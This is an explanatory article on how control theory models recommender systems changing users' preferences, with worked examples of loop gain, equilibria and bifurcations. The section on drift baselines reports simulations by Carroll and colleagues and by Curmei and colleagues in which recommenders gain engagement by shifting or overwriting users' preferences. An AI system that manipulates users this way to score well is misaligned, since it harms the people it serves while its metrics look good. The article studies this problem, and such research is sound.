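# Can control theory predict how recommender systems change their users' preferences?

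## The feedback loop between a recommender and its user

A recommender system is software that chooses which items an online platform shows each user, such as the next video on YouTube, the films on a Netflix home page or the stories in a news app. Most recommenders record what people click, watch or buy, use this to estimate what each person likes, and show more of it. But what people see can also change what they like. When it does, the recommender's earlier choices affect the behaviour it uses to make later ones, so the recommender and its user form a feedback loop.

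Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies such loops. Its stock example is the thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. The field has theorems about when a loop settles, when it splits between several outcomes and when it oscillates. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have applied these theorems to people's preferences, hoping to predict how a recommender will change what its users like. In this work, the user takes the place of the room as the "plant", the engineers' word for the system under control. The theorems are useful here only to the extent that a person can be accurately modelled this way.

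### One trip round the loop

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a cycle that begins when a modern platform uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each user is to engage with each item, as measured by behaviour such as clicks, likes or watch time. In one influential design, the model holds a list of numbers for each user and each item, typically 20 to 100 of them. To score an item for a user, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If a user's list had 0.9 for comedy and 0.2 for horror, a pure comedy, with 1 for comedy and 0 for horror, would score 0.9. (In real models the entries seldom have such tidy meanings.) The platform shows the user the items with the highest scores. The user clicks, watches or scrolls past, and the platform adds this reaction to its data and updates the user's numbers. The item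 may also change the user's taste, so that they like comedy slightly more or slightly less in the next round.

In control terms the recommender is the controller, the part that chooses inputs to the plant from measurements of it. Write r(t) for what it shows at step t, x(t) for the user's preference, and y(t) for the behaviour that the platform observes. Two equations then describe the user:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t))

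y(t) = g(x(t), r(t))

The function f describes how content changes preference, and researchers have proposed several competing versions of it. The function g turns preference, x, into behaviour, y. The platform records y but cannot observe x directly, so y can be misleading even in very simple cases. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about boredom, in which x is a viewer's attention span and r is the quality of the video. At each step, the new attention span is half the old one plus the quality, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1 and attention starts at 4, attention falls to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and approaches 2. Watch time falls with it, so it would be wrong to infer from the decline that the videos had got worse.

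Control engineers call x the state, meaning the variables that, together with future inputs, determine what a system does next. The recommender's state is its estimate of the user, so the state of the whole loop contains both x and that estimate. Feedback can also run through the estimate alone, when recommendations change the estimate and the estimate changes the recommendations while the user's preference stays fixed. Dean and colleagues exclude a family of models that work this way. Such a loop can narrow what a person sees, but we can't use it to learn about changes in what the person likes.

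### What it means for a loop to settle

The argument from here on relies mostly on five terms, and a toy rule can illustrate all of them. Let x be a user's preference, from −1 (strong dislike) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (strong liking), and suppose that one trip round the loop changes x to kx − x³. The rule does not describe any actual person. The number k measures how strongly the recommender and user together reinforce a slight preference.

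| Term | Meaning | In the toy loop |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | A state that the loop does not leave once it is there | With k = 1.2, the value 0.447 is one, since 1.2 × 0.447 − 0.447³ = 0.447 |
| Stable equilibrium | An equilibrium to which the loop returns after a small disturbance | Push x from 0.447 to 0.5, and it goes to 0.475, then 0.463, and so back |
| Basin of attraction | The set of starting states that lead to a given stable equilibrium | With k = 1.2, every start above 0 leads to 0.447 and every start below 0 to −0.447 |
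| Loop gain | The factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small change in preference | Near 0, with k = 1.2, a leaning of 0.010 becomes 0.012: the gain is 1.2 |
| Bifurcation | A change in the number or stability of equilibria when a parameter crosses a threshold | With k = 0.8 the only equilibrium is 0; once k passes 1 there are three |

Disturbances die away where the gain is smaller than 1 in absolute value and grow where it is larger. The gain depends on the user's current preference. With k = 1.2, it is 1.2 near neutral but only 0.6 near a preference of 0.447, so a small disturbance drives a neutral user away from neutral, while a user near 0.447 settles back there.

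Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, found a bifurcation that matters more in practice. They modelled a network of people who all receive the same recommendation, a number between 0 and 1, from an operator who wants everyone's opinion to reach 1. People give a recommendation less weight the further it lies from their own opinion. For one setting of that sensitivity, the threshold is a recommendation of 0.7835. Below it, the recommended value is the only opinion on which the network can agree and remain, so a recommendation of 0.4 leads opinion to settle at 0.4. Above it, a second stable equilibrium appears, far from the target. Solving their equation for a recommendation of 0.9 puts that equilibrium at about 0.05 and shows that a network agreed on any opinion below about 0.55 will move towards it. A network that starts out agreed on 0.5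 therefore ends up at about 0.05, and a milder recommendation would have served the operator better. This result depends partly on the form of the equation, in which people who reject a recommendation move towards 0 instead of keeping the opinion they had. Even so, extrapolating from small recommendations to large ones would miss the threshold.

### Settling is not staying put

A stable feedback loop may settle on preferences far from those the user started with. Stability is therefore much less reassuring here than it usually is in engineering.

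De Pasquale and colleagues work through an example in which a user's preference runs from 0 to 1 and, at each step, moves a fraction α of the way towards whatever the recommender shows: x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αr(t). The recommender shows content at 1 to anyone whose preference is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty steps. Both are approaching stable equilibria, where a small disturbance would die out, yet the loop has moved each user across nearly half the scale.

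De Pasquale and colleagues then replace a share of the recommendations with random ones, which keeps opinions away from the extremes and makes them fluctuate, but opinions can still stay fairly close to the extremes. If one item in five is random, a user whose preference is above 0.5 sees items that average 0.9, and the preference hovers around 0.9. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar theorem. It guarantees that opinions in the paper's model reach a steady state, which they do by approaching the opinions of the creators whom users keep watching.

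Caltech's *Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to a control textbook, defines an equilibrium as globally asymptotically stable if all starting states converge to it. This strongest form of stability is ideal for a machine, but for preferences it is in one respect the most troubling, because everybody ends up liking the same thing, whatever they liked before.

A loop can have an unstable equilibrium without running away, because instability describes what happens near that point, not how far the loop can move a user. In the toy loop with k = 1.2, the neutral point is unstable, but a user who starts with a leaning of 0.01 settles at 0.447, well short of the end of the scale. No user who starts between −1 and 1 ever leaves that range.

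### Drift from what?

If stability does not measure drift, we need another measure. Preference drift is the difference between a user's preference under a recommender and the same user's preference under a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can change the size of the drift and occasionally whether there seems to be any.

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models how much the feedback loop can affect a user's opinion. One user reads a news aggregator on which every article takes one of two sides, +1 or −1. The user's new opinion is a weighted average of the current opinion, the latest article, and an anchor, which is a fixed prior opinion that keeps pulling the user back. In one set-up, the weights are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the anchor is 0.30, and 95 per cent of the time the recommender shows the side with the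 higher click rate so far. The simulated histories split into two groups, depending on which side comes to dominate the recommendations. The paper's formulas give an average long-run opinion of 0.60 when the positive side dominates and −0.30 when the negative side does. With articles picked at random, the average would be 0.15.

How far the recommender has moved these users depends on the baseline. Compared with their initial opinion of 0.30, one has gone up by 0.30 and the other down by 0.60. Compared with random articles, which would have moved either user from 0.30 to 0.15, each has moved by 0.45, in opposite directions. Someone who measured only how extreme opinions are would find no change in the second user, who began at 0.30 and ended at −0.30. Rossi and colleagues use random recommendations as their baseline and call the difference "opinion distortion". This usefully separates the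 effect of personalisation from the effect of reading any news.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider both baselines and are satisfied with neither. Initial preferences are a crude standard because people's tastes change anyway, and a system that froze them would be no improvement. They would like to know how preferences would develop in someone with access to all content and the ability to take it in. No such person exists, so they use a random recommender as an approximation and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

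A third candidate is the "uncontrolled equilibrium", the opinions that people's prior beliefs and contacts would have produced without a recommender. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) penalises a recommender for moving opinions away from it. This equilibrium is perhaps the closest candidate to what critics of recommenders have in mind, but it is also the hardest to observe. A platform can give some users a random or chronological feed, but the uncontrolled equilibrium has to be calculated from a model.

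Engagement cannot stand in for any of these because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well if the user stayed engaged. They trained two recommenders on simulated users, one to maximise immediate engagement and the other to maximise engagement over a longer horizon. The long-horizon recommender achieved more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But the items users chose under it were worth −0.08 by their initial preferences, against 1.99 under the other recommender. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so these figures don't indicate how common manipulation is, but they show that engagement can rise even when preferences drift a lot.

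### How the user came to be the plant

Early work applied control theory to recommenders for purposes other than studying drift. In *Using Control Theory for Stable and Efficient Recommender Systems* (2012), Jambor, Wang and Lathia wanted to hold a system's accuracy steady without retraining it more than necessary. The plant, or system being controlled, was the recommender itself. Its input was the number of new ratings used in each day's training, and its output was its prediction error. A standard industrial controller adjusted the input according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error was changing. On a million film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, a slightly relaxed accuracy target cut computation by up to 15 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. A looser target cut computation by up to 55 per cent and reduced accuracy by at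 most 6.2 per cent. The users had given their ratings long before, so the controller could not affect them. Jambor and colleagues mention changes of taste among the factors that a later system might treat as disturbance or noise.

In 2018, Rossi and colleagues placed the user's opinion inside the loop. Their model's state has five components: how often the recommender has shown each side, how often the user has clicked on each, and the user's current opinion. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, count it among the first frameworks to close the loop, with a single user and a simple recommender. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, extended the idea to many users who also influence one another, and tried a controller that plans ahead using predictions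 of how opinions will evolve. In the same year, Dean and colleagues described work from psychology, game theory and machine learning in the common terms of states, inputs and outputs.

De Pasquale and colleagues now apply that form to recommenders in general. Users, recommender and content creators each have a state, an update rule and an output that serves as an input to others. Designing a recommender then becomes a control problem, though they say hardly anyone designs recommenders that way at present. Mariano and Frasca, in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), identify cases in which recommendations that are optimal for the chosen objective no longer guarantee that the loop is stable.

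### What a prediction would have to deliver

A prediction that users' preferences will change is too vague to be useful unless it also gives at least the direction, size, or speed of the change, or the conditions under which it begins.

Whether feedback narrows or broadens a user's preferences is less obvious than talk of filter bubbles suggests. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated a feedback loop on data from online retail and music streaming, with a recommender that retrains periodically on the behaviour it has influenced. Heavier reliance on recommendations could make each individual's consumption more varied, even as demand across the whole population often concentrated on popular items. The simulation measured consumption and not preference, but it is a reason not to assume that feedback always narrows. In a loop with several stable equilibria,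 the direction of change depends on the basin of attraction in which a user starts. For users near a border between basins, a tiny error in measuring the starting point can reverse the forecast.

The size of the change is the distance between the equilibrium and the baseline. Calculating it requires estimates of how much one item moves a person and how strongly an anchor pulls them back. Calculating the speed also requires the length of a step in real time. In De Pasquale and colleagues' loop, a user covers 90 per cent of the distance to the equilibrium in 22 steps with α = 0.1, and in about 229 with α = 0.01. Those 22 steps take an evening if each is one short video, or five months if each is a week's viewing. De Pasquale and colleagues note that platforms choose items within seconds or minutes, whereas opinions shift over weeks or months. A forecast must therefore state the length of a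 step before its predicted speed can be tested.

Control theory should be strongest at predicting the conditions for onset. Whether a neutral user will tip depends only on whether the loop gain at neutral is above or below 1, so a rough estimate may be enough if the gain is not close to 1. But even a rough estimate requires data on real users. Dean and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had used models of this kind mainly to anticipate social effects or design remedies for them, and seldom to monitor working platforms. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues still listed the scarcity of validated models among the field's main obstacles.

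## Competing models of how content changes preferences

Models of preference drift differ most in f, the function that describes how content changes preferences. Under averaging, a user's preference moves part of the way towards the content they see. Adding an anchor also pulls the preference back towards a fixed prior preference. Under biased assimilation, preferences move towards content users already like and away from content they dislike. Under satiation, users like something less after consuming a lot of it, and their liking recovers after a break.

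Suppose a recommender shows someone the same item ten times and then stops. The table shows how much the person likes the item under each rule, on a scale from −1 to 1. The step sizes are only illustrative.

| Rule | Effect of each showing | Liking after ten showings, from 0.2 | The same, from −0.2 | User who began at 0.2, after ten steps without the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Moves a tenth of the way to 1 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
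| Averaging with an anchor | The same, plus a tenth of the way back to the starting value | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Biased assimilation | Strengthens the existing leaning, with η = 0.1 in the rule described below | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| Satiation | Falls by less each time, towards 0.3 below the starting value | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.20 |

The same ten showings turn a mild liking into a strong one or into a slight dislike, depending on the rule. Someone who starts with a mild dislike ends up liking the item under both kinds of averaging and disliking it more under the other two rules. So without knowing f, we can't predict even the direction of drift. We may be able to tell the rules apart by whether the effect lasts, since it does under averaging and biased assimilation but fades under an anchor or satiation (last column).

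The loop gain shows whether a rule reinforces or opposes a small difference in preference. With the item held fixed, averaging has a gain of 0.9 in this example, so a 0.40 difference in liking between two users shrinks to 0.36 after one showing. The anchor lowers the gain to 0.8. Biased assimilation has a gain of 1.1 near neutral, so it reinforces slight leanings, but its gain falls to 0.83 near full liking, where the preference settles. With satiation, each showing makes the next one less welcome.

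These results can change if the recommender shows an item more often to people who like it more. Averaging then also becomes reinforcing, because liking leads to exposure and exposure to more liking. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, found that recommenders which concentrate more on their current best guesses can polarise users of this kind. Under biased assimilation, preferences can reinforce themselves even if the recommender doesn't respond to what users like.

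### Averaging, with and without an anchor

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses averaging to represent the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more as they become familiar. Its rule is the same as in De Pasquale and colleagues' example, except that it describes the user's tastes and the item with lists of numbers. Each item moves the user's tastes a fraction γ of the distance toward it.

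They simulated this rule with 1,000 items and γ = 0.1. When the recommender chose items at random, preferences stayed near the centre of the space. When it always showed the item with the highest estimated score (a greedy policy), preferences converged on a single item. They also tried a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's preferences had recently moved. It achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender because it kept changing the user's preferences. Varied consumption is therefore no better than engagement as a sign that a recommender isn't changing users' preferences.

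When tastes have many dimensions, averaging may move a user away from some items as it moves them towards another. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, object that someone who discovers the Rolling Stones need not stop liking the Beatles. Their model changes only the distance between the listener and the song they hear, and the change fades as the listener forgets.

Curmei and colleagues base the anchor on hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to a baseline after a change. Their rule moves the preference a fixed fraction of the way back to its baseline at each step, whatever the recommender shows. Adding this rule to the mere-exposure rule gives averaging with an anchor. If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the preference settles at a weighted average of the item and the baseline, with weights proportional to the strength of the pull toward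 each. If the pulls are equal, the preference settles halfway between the two.

A recommendation's pull on a user's opinion may also depend on whether the user clicks on it. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a recommendation directly changes the opinions of only the users who click on it. Other users' opinions depend on their anchors and the people around them.

### Biased assimilation

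Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's preference p and an item q as lists of numbers, each scaled to have length 1. The user's affinity for the item, p·q, is the same kind of score that a recommender computes from such lists. It runs from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for a perfect match. After seeing q, the user's preference becomes

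p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1.

A positive affinity moves the preference towards the item and a negative one moves it away. An item the user is indifferent to has no effect. The number η sets how impressionable the user is.

To see what happens under repetition, split p into a part that points along q and a part at right angles to it. Each showing multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the other unchanged. Rescaling shrinks both in the same proportion, so the ratio of the right-angle part to the part along q falls by a factor of 1 + η. The square of that ratio is (p·q)⁻² − 1, and after t showings

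(p(t)·q)⁻² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × [(p(0)·q)⁻² − 1].

Take η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.1. The bracket is 99, and 25 showings divide it by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which leaves 0.84 and an affinity of about 0.74. Affinity rises slowly at first, reaching only 0.25 after ten showings, and passes 0.99 by the fiftieth. A user who starts at −0.1 follows the mirror image of this path and ends up strongly disliking the item. (The proposition as printed has the exponent −t, which would give 0.31 after 25 showings, but its proof gives −2t.)

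This makes affinity very easy to maximise. The recommender can pick any item the user likes even slightly and keep showing it. In the example, its total shortfall from a perfect score of 1 per step is about 18, whether it runs for a hundred steps or a million. Starting with a better-matched item reduces the shortfall but doesn't change the eventual score. If the platform doesn't know which side of an item the user is on, it can show one of two roughly opposed items for a while, add up the reactions and switch if the total is negative. Even a wrong first choice helps, because pushing the user away from one item pushes them towards the other.

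Dean and Morgenstern point out that a successful policy may learn very little about users and instead change their preferences to match what it recommends. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a recommender has learned what its users prefer. If the platform shows each user the available item closest to their preferences, users near the same item converge on it, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". This can happen without the population splitting into two camps.

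They then consider a different goal: keeping the user's preference where it started. Repeatedly showing the closest item fails unless it matches the preference exactly, because the preference still moves to the item. A random mix of items can do much better. Suppose preferences are directions on a map and a user's points due north. The catalogue has nothing due north, but it has one item 30 degrees east of north and another 30 degrees west of north. If the recommender shows each half the time, their sideways pushes cancel on average and the user stays close to north.

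The same mix fails if the items lie 60 degrees to either side, because they are then so far apart that liking one means moving away from the other. A user who happens to see the eastern item a little more often is drawn further east. In general, the preference converges to the dominant eigenvector of the matrix that describes the average push, which is the direction the matrix stretches most. This matrix is the sum of qqᵀ over the items, weighted by how often the recommender shows each. In the 30-degree case, it multiplies the northward part of the preference by 0.75 and the eastward part by 0.25. In the 60-degree case, these factors are swapped. A catalogue is rich enough if some mix of its items makes the user's initial preference the most stretched direction, which usually requires items fairly close to that preference on several sides.

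The convergence theorem also assumes that people become less impressionable over time, with η shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t. If η stays constant, every new item shifts the user's preference a little, so it never fully settles. The platform must also know the initial preference, which in practice it would have to infer from ratings.

Biased assimilation also complicates using random content as a baseline for drift. Dean and Morgenstern cite a theorem by Hązła and colleagues (2019) showing that if people follow this rule with constant η and all see the same randomly chosen content, the population almost surely polarises in the long run. A comparison with a random feed would then miss the polarisation that the random feed caused.

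### Satiation, aversion and surprise

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each item a satiation level s, which starts at 0. Let u(t) be 1 when the recommender shows the item and 0 when it doesn't. Leaving out random noise, the rule is

s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + u(t)), with enjoyment b − λs(t).

Here b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, ρ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next step, and λ sets how much satiation reduces enjoyment. With b = 3, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 3, four plays in a row bring enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and about 0.4. If the listener then skips one turn, the next play brings about 1.6. Because ρ is below 1, satiation fades during a rest, and the underlying taste, b, never changes. Someone who measured preferences just after a binge would find drift that soon disappeared.

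Satiation can also reverse the effect of a greedy recommender. Leqi and colleagues proved that, when all items have the same b, ρ and λ, always choosing the currently most enjoyable item cycles through the catalogue, and that no other policy does better. A recommender that would narrow tastes under biased assimilation therefore provides variety under satiation, without being designed to. But if one item has a high enough b, the greedy policy may keep playing it even though playing it less often would bring more enjoyment overall.

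Attraction and aversion can coexist in one population. *Optimal Recommendations under Attraction, Aversion, and Social Influence* (Lu, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2014) models a user who follows inherent interests with probability α, adopts the average of past recommendations with probability γ, and adopts the exact opposite of that average with probability δ. Without influence from friends, the user's long-run interest in a topic averages α times the inherent interest plus (γ − δ) times the average recommendation. For example, if the inherent interest is 0.3, α is 0.5 and the recommender always shows the topic at full strength, 1, then a user with γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 has an average interest of 0.45, while a user with those two values swapped has an average of −0.15.

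Curmei and colleagues add a rule based on operant conditioning, in which rewards and punishments change behaviour. The user in their model compares each item with a weighted average of past experience, and the user's preferences move towards the item if it is better than expected and away from it if it is worse. (The printed formula has this comparison backwards.) In simulations with a greedy recommender, the user's preferences oscillate. When an item is better than expected, the user likes it more, so the recommender shows it again. Expectations then catch up, and a small disappointment turns liking into boredom. The recommender keeps showing the item while interest collapses. Eventually expectations fall far enough that another item is better than expected, and the cycle starts again. Under the paper's other rules, the same recommender takes the user's preferences to a single item (mere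 exposure) or to the baseline (hedonic adaptation).

### Which rule do people follow?

Psychologists have studied mere exposure for decades, often with meaningless stimuli such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them. Curmei and colleagues think an experiment with pictures of fictitious products is closer to what recommenders do. Each additional exposure to a product's proportions raised their rated attractiveness by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain was only 0.03. For someone at the middle of the scale, these gains correspond very roughly to γ = 0.07 and γ = 0.01. How people encounter an item may therefore matter as much as how often they see it.

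*The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin et al., 2015) provides a useful test of averaging and biased assimilation because its odours ranged from unpleasant to very pleasant. Participants repeatedly smelled and rated them in sessions spaced over time. Averaging predicts that the most unpleasant odours should gain most, since they have furthest to rise. Biased assimilation predicts that neutral odours should stay neutral and unpleasant ones should get worse. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant odours and did not change for unpleasant or very pleasant ones, which fits neither prediction. The results are especially hard to reconcile with the claim that people move away from what they dislike, although liking for a smell may not change in the same way as liking for a film or a political argument.

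Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from earlier models of opinion polarisation and did not test it on recommender data, so applying it to tastes in general relies on an analogy with opinions. Grünter and colleagues do not assume that disliked content repels people. Instead, people in their model give less weight to distant recommendations. They too justify their equation by appealing to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour what fits their existing beliefs, and they evaluate it in simulations.

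Timing also matters, though the simplest rules ignore it. The laboratory study *When twice is better than once* found that repetition increased liking when other items came in between, but not when the repeats were consecutive. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment with fictitious news media, cites evidence that about ten presentations reliably produce the mere exposure effect and that the effect can reverse for some stimuli, especially after thirty or more. A single value of γ can't describe both the rise in liking and its reversal.

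Music streaming shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) analysed 125,000 users who had each encountered at least one of 124 newly released tracks forty times within two months. The probability that a user played at least 30 seconds of a track rose at first, peaked at about twelve exposures and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most listeners presumably knew already, it only declined. The fitted curve for the new releases rises by only about a percentage point or less before the peak, then falls from about 80 per cent to 75 per cent by the fortieth exposure. The fit is imperfect, and the sample consists mostly of fans, who had less room to become keener.

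In their 2023 paper, Sguerra and colleagues repeated the analysis on 52,000 users of the streaming service Deezer and divided the histories into four groups by total number of exposures. Three groups showed the rise and fall, while the group with the fewest exposures showed only a decline. This supports a mixture of mere exposure and satiation, but less strongly than it seems to, because sorting people by how often they came back to a song partly selects those whose interest grew. The 2022 paper discusses a meta-analysis of laboratory work, covering 268 curves from 81 articles, that found a rise and fall overall but the opposite shape for sounds.

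Satiation also has some support from video data. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) examined a month of logs covering 27,285 users and about 322 million interactions. Among similarly active users, those who watched the same categories more repetitively were less likely to return the next day. Boredom could explain this, but so could other differences between people who watch a narrow range of videos and people who watch a broad one.

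The evidence for an anchor is harder to interpret, because satiation predicts the same declines. Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which happiness with a chosen sticker fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute, and happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to remove the item and test again after a rest. A satiated listener should then enjoy the song as much as at first, while one who had returned to an anchor should not. Much of the evidence for operant conditioning comes from animals, and Curmei and colleagues found no sign in the psychological literature of the oscillations that their version predicts.

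Different rules may also fit different people. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to three sets of film ratings and classified between 14.0 and 19.6 per cent of users as strongly attracted or strongly averse. In the MovieLens data, 9.0 per cent were strongly attracted and 7.0 per cent strongly averse. Allowing for these tendencies reduced the error in predicted ratings by 6 to 12 per cent compared with a standard model. But the datasets recorded the films people rated, not the films a recommender showed them, so the estimates indicate how people responded to their own past viewing. If people do differ in this way, the average drift across a population could be close to zero even while many individuals moved a long way in opposite directions.

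All these rules also leave out what the user thinks of the recommender. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people rated songs after seeing a cue that a recommender expected them to like or dislike each one. The cues shifted their ratings, and "dislike" cues appeared to lower ratings more when people trusted the system. However, one statistical test found no significant effect of the system's accuracy (p = 0.28). If this holds outside the laboratory, the same song could change a person's taste by different amounts depending on how the platform presents it.

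Finally, a lasting change in what people watch may not involve a change in f. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes the after-effects of a temporary campaign on a real platform to what the recommender had learned about its users, rather than to habits the users had formed.

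## The point at which personalisation makes a neutral preference unstable

Averaging can reinforce a slight preference once a recommender shows people more of what they already like. We can calculate exactly when this starts for one user and two kinds of item.

Suppose every item takes one of two sides, +1 or −1, and the user's preference x lies between them, with 0 as neutral. The recommender estimates x as z and shows a +1 item with probability e^(az)/(e^(az) + e^(−az)), the softmax rule. The average item is then tanh(az), an S-shaped function that is 0 when z is 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. The exploitation parameter a sets how strongly the recommender favours the side it estimates the user prefers. At a = 0 it picks at random. At z = 0.1, a slight leaning towards +1, it shows 60 per cent +1 items if a = 2 and 69 per cent if a = 4.

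Writing z′ and x′ for the rates at which z and x change, the loop is

z′ = k(x − z)

x′ = α(x₀ − x) + γ(tanh(az) − x).

The estimate moves towards the preference at speed k. The preference follows averaging with an anchor, with a pull of strength α towards the anchor x₀ and a pull of strength γ towards the content. This model simplifies one by Lankireddy and colleagues to two items and adds the anchor.

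### Deriving the loop gain

At an equilibrium, neither quantity changes. The estimate is therefore correct (z = x), and the preference x* satisfies

x* = (αx₀ + γ tanh(ax*))/(α + γ).

To find out whether the equilibrium is stable, move the preference a small distance u from x* and the estimate a small distance v. Near x*, the average item changes by a(1 − tanh²(ax*)) for each unit of change in the estimate. Call this slope s. The small distances then follow

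v′ = k(u − v)

u′ = −(α + γ)u + γs·v.

A linear system of this kind returns to rest if its matrix of coefficients has a negative trace and a positive determinant. The trace is −(α + γ + k), which is always negative. The determinant is k[(α + γ) − γs]. Since k only multiplies the bracket, it cannot change the sign, and the equilibrium is stable when

γa(1 − tanh²(ax*))/(α + γ) < 1.

The left-hand side is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a change in the preference. If the preference rises by 0.01, the estimate eventually rises by 0.01 too, and the average item by s times as much. If the content stayed at that new average, the preference would settle higher by a fraction γ/(α + γ) of the change in content. If that rise is more than 0.01, the leaning grows on each trip.

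For a user whose anchor is neutral, the gain at x = 0 is γa/(α + γ), so the threshold is a = 1 + α/γ. This depends only on the ratio of the two pulls, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Doubling only the anchor's pull raises the threshold, so the neutral preference stays stable under more exploitation.

The learning speed k doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how fast a user leaves neutral and sometimes in which direction. With α = γ = 0.15 and a = 4, a small leaning doubles in about 3.5 units of time if k = 1, and in about 18 if k = 0.05. With the same values, consider a user who leans slightly towards +1, at 0.05, when the recommender's first estimate is −0.05. If k = 1, the recommender corrects its estimate in time and the user ends up on the positive side. If k = 0.05, it shows mostly −1 items for long enough to pull the user across neutral, so the user develops the negative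 leaning that the recommender had wrongly estimated.

### From one outcome to two

The table uses α = γ = 0.15, the weights Rossi and colleagues gave to the anchor and the latest article in the earlier example. It shows where the preference settles for a user with a neutral anchor and for one with an anchor of 0.3.

| a | Loop gain at neutral | Stable outcomes, anchor 0 | Stable outcomes, anchor 0.3 |
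|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.43 or −0.43 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.48 or −0.48 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.49 or −0.49 | 0.65 or −0.30 |

With a neutral anchor, the threshold is a = 2. Past it, 0 is still an equilibrium, but any disturbance sends the user to one side or the other. The two new equilibria start at 0 and move apart continuously but quickly as a rises, reaching about ±0.09 when a is 1 per cent above the threshold and ±0.25 when it is 10 per cent above. They can never pass ±0.5, because the anchor has as much influence as the content. At a = 4, they are at ±0.48, and 98 per cent of the items come from one side. The gain there is only 0.17, so it is very hard for a small disturbance to dislodge the user.

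Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its graph, and it is common in models of opinion. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) gives a similar threshold for people who influence one another. The neutral opinion is stable until their responsiveness exceeds a damping rate divided by the strength of reinforcement. In the two-item loop, the damping rate is α + γ and the strength of reinforcement is γ.

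A pitchfork bifurcation needs symmetry between the two sides, and few users are likely to have an anchor at exactly 0. *Control of Agreement and Disagreement Cascades with Distributed Inputs* (2021) shows how constant inputs break up the symmetric split in a related model, and an anchor of 0.3 has the same effect here. A user with that anchor has only one outcome at a = 4, where a neutral user already has two. A second outcome appears when a passes about 4.32, well away from the first, at about −0.22. This is a fold bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium appear together while the existing equilibrium stays stable. The network of Grünter and colleagues splits in the same way.

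After a fold, two people with the same anchor and the same recommender can have opposite preferences because of what they saw long ago. At a = 5, the unstable equilibrium is at −0.12, and if a user's preference and the estimate of it both start below that value, the user settles at −0.30. A user at 0.64 hardly moves when the operator raises a from 4 to 5. If the operator then lowers a, a user at −0.30 stays on the negative side until a falls below 4.32, when the stable negative equilibrium disappears and the preference moves to about 0.65.

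A user's preference can drift far without a bifurcation. With random content, a user with an anchor of 0.3 would settle at a preference of 0.15. At a = 4, the recommender moves this user by 0.49, slightly more than the 0.48 it moves the neutral user, even though this user crosses no threshold. Most of that movement happens below a = 2. The threshold is therefore a good warning for people who are close to neutral, but it works poorly for those who already lean to one side.

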